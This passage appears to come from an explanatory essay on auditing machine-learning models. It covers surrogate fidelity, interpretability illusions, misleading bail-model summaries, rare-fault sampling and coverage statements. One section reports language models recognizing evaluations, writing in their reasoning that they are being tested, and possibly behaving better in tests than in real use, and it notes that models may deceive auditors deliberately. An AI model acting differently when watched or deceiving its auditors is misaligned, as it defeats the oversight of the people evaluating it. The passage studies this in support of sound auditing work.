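Even a correctly measured average fidelity may mean little without a baseline. If the network approves 97% of applicants, the summary "approve everyone" has 97% fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* therefore also measures whether a surrogate outperforms a reference predictor. A surrogate may also leave out the behaviour that makes the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* found high-fidelity surrogates that predicted the true outcomes worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

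### Matching the model only on familiar data

A summary that is accurate for every group can become inaccurate when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer compares lists of numbers, one for each position in a text, to determine which earlier parts of the text to use. Researchers often shorten these lists to the directions in which they vary most, so that they can plot them and work out what the network is doing.

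The networks learned to predict which bracket type had to close next in sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the networks by shortening the lists to four numbers each. A simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data, but it often gave different answers on new patterns, which the original still nearly always got right.

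The shortened lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. This was enough for familiar patterns, but the original network relied on finer details for new ones, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated it. Another simplification limited the network to one earlier position at a time. This version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone who studied only this version would have overestimated the original.

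Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger networks that learned to complete Java code. When they simplified one component that copies earlier names, 75% of the predictions of repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in other programming languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so not every change in the data makes a summary worse. These networks were tiny compared with commercial language models.

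A summary can drop a feature that matters to the model because the feature accounts for little of the variation in the model's internal numbers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its internal numbers varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but could only guess at the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better.

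For the bank, the change might be a new ten-year loan that hardly anyone had applied for when it fitted the tree. Falling fidelity is an early warning, and the bank can measure it by running the tree and the network on each month's applications, without waiting years to see who repays. Refitting the tree on those applications may help, but the tree could still leave out features that account for little of the variation.

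Random samples also go out of date. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent conversations from OpenAI's service.

### Equally faithful summaries that give different reasons

When two features nearly always go together, a summary can use either one and match the model equally well. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an extreme case in which two features are always equal. The summary has perfect fidelity even though it uses the first feature and the model uses only the second.

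Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how such summaries affect people. They surveyed 47 law students, who most wanted to keep race and gender out of bail decisions and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender but ignored the other two features, and wrote three rule summaries of it. They showed each of 41 students from the survey either the model itself or one of the summaries, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

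| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with only the two features students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender raised trust from about 10% to 70% or more, although the researchers had warned everyone that the summaries showed only correlations. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance, but the jump from 10% is too large to dismiss that way. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

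The misleading summaries still disagreed with the model on 2–3% of defendants. In a test set of about 8,000 people, the last summary would get about 140 wrong. An expert could read those cases and might notice that race made the difference in many of them. This check fails if the substitute features predict race perfectly, because then there are no disagreements to read.

An auditor can also fit several summaries, each leaving out different features. If they are equally faithful but give different reasons, fidelity cannot show which reasons the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask for summaries organized by race and gender, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this works reliably. Changing a defendant's recorded race while keeping everything else the same is a more direct test, but it requires permission to run the model.

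Explanations of single predictions can conflict too. Rawal and colleagues applied two methods to the same prediction for a 30-year-old in a diabetes data set. One method showed that the patient's age lowered the predicted risk, and the other showed that it raised the risk. Both could be right, because one measures how much knowing the patient's age should change a guess about the model's output, while the other measures how the output changes when the age itself changes. A doctor who sees only one of the explanations cannot tell which of these it measures.

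### Language models that recognize tests

An auditor can draw test conversations at random and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently in tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked it which came from tests and which from real conversations. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

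A model may recognize a test without acting on that knowledge, so Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, it wrote that it was being tested in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These thoughts also appeared to influence its decisions more often in the tests than in simulated conversations.

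The sampling formula cannot correct for this. If a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test, it could pass 10,000 recognizable tests. The formula would then give an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of misbehaviour, which would be correct for tests of that kind but far too low for real use. A model may also deceive its auditors deliberately, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to this.

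One remedy is to make tests look like real use. In tests where GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, its rates on all of Williams and colleagues' measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in ordinary use.

Testing is harder for agents that edit files or send messages, because an untested model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the agent's tool responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A separate model was then given a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

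These figures come from a company's study of its own models, and newer models may detect different clues. A developer can repeat the recognition test for each release and publish the rates for tests and real use side by side.

### Searching for rare faults

Random samples are an inefficient way to find a fault when the auditor already suspects where it is. Suppose the bank worries about self-employed people who want long loans, who make up 1% of applicants. It checks 300 random decisions from this group and 300 from everyone else, and finds six errors in the first set and none in the second. To estimate the overall error rate, it weights each group by its share of applicants:

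$$\hat e=\sum_g w_g\,\hat e_g = 0.01\times 2\% + 0.99\times 0\% = 0.02\%.$$

Six hundred random applications would have included only about six from the suspect group, with an 11% chance of showing an error. The targeted sample is much better at finding this fault, but it doesn't cover the other 99% of applicants, so the bank needs both samples. For those other applicants, the 300 clean decisions show only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

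Auditors of a language model may know which behaviour they fear but not which inputs cause it. They can instruct the model to misbehave, but the resulting examples may not resemble those that would occur in real use. Xun and colleagues measured this difference with a small language model and 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, such as swearing or using Chinese characters. The behaviours' frequencies ranged from one in ten answers to one in 100,000. The researchers collected a billion answers to learn what the behaviours normally look like.

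Written instructions produced the behaviour with little compute, but the answers remained very different from natural ones, and running the model more than about 100,000 times to choose better instructions hardly helped. Training the model on natural examples did as well after about a million runs and then continued to improve, but it requires many natural examples, which the auditor lacks. No method produced realistic answers with little compute. A failure produced by instructions therefore shows that the model can produce the behaviour, but not how often it happens or what usually triggers it.

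For behaviours that come in degrees, an auditor can approach the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for answers that run on far too long. In a simplified example, 10% of random prompts produce more than 1,000 words. The program makes variations of those prompts, keeps the ones that still pass 1,000 words, and finds that 10% of them exceed 3,000. It repeats this from the new set, where 30% exceed 10,000. The probability of an answer over 10,000 words is then

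$$0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.003.$$

Each stage measures a fairly common event, so the method needs far fewer runs than direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates for 12 models, in some cases with only 200 runs. However, their program builds prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also requires partial successes to build on, and Xun and colleagues point out that most unwanted behaviours have none, since an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't.

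### Stating what an audit covered

A summary should come with a statement of where it applies. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting *coverage*, the share of test cases on which an explanation fits the model acceptably well. The bank could print a note like this beside its tree:

- **Data:** 10,000 applications from last year, with no loans longer than nine years.
- **Fidelity:** 97% overall and 40% for self-employed applicants.
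- **Random audit:** 300 of the network's decisions, with no errors found. The error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
- **Targeted audit:** 300 decisions on self-employed applicants who wanted long loans, with six errors.

A loan officer who reads this knows not to use the tree for self-employed applicants and not to assume that it works for ten-year loans.

Outside auditors can produce such a statement only if they have enough access. With permission to run the model, they can draw their own random sample, change one feature at a time and test unusual inputs. Access to the model's internal workings allows further checks, though wrong feature labels can mislead auditors. Williams and colleagues tested how much access to the models' written reasoning matters by hiding it from the program that checked for misaligned behaviour in the WildChat conversations. The average error of the forecasts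 rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. An outsider with public conversations and permission to run the model can therefore make rough estimates of common misbehaviour in chat. Agents that use tools are harder to audit from outside because a realistic simulation requires code and records that usually only the developer has.
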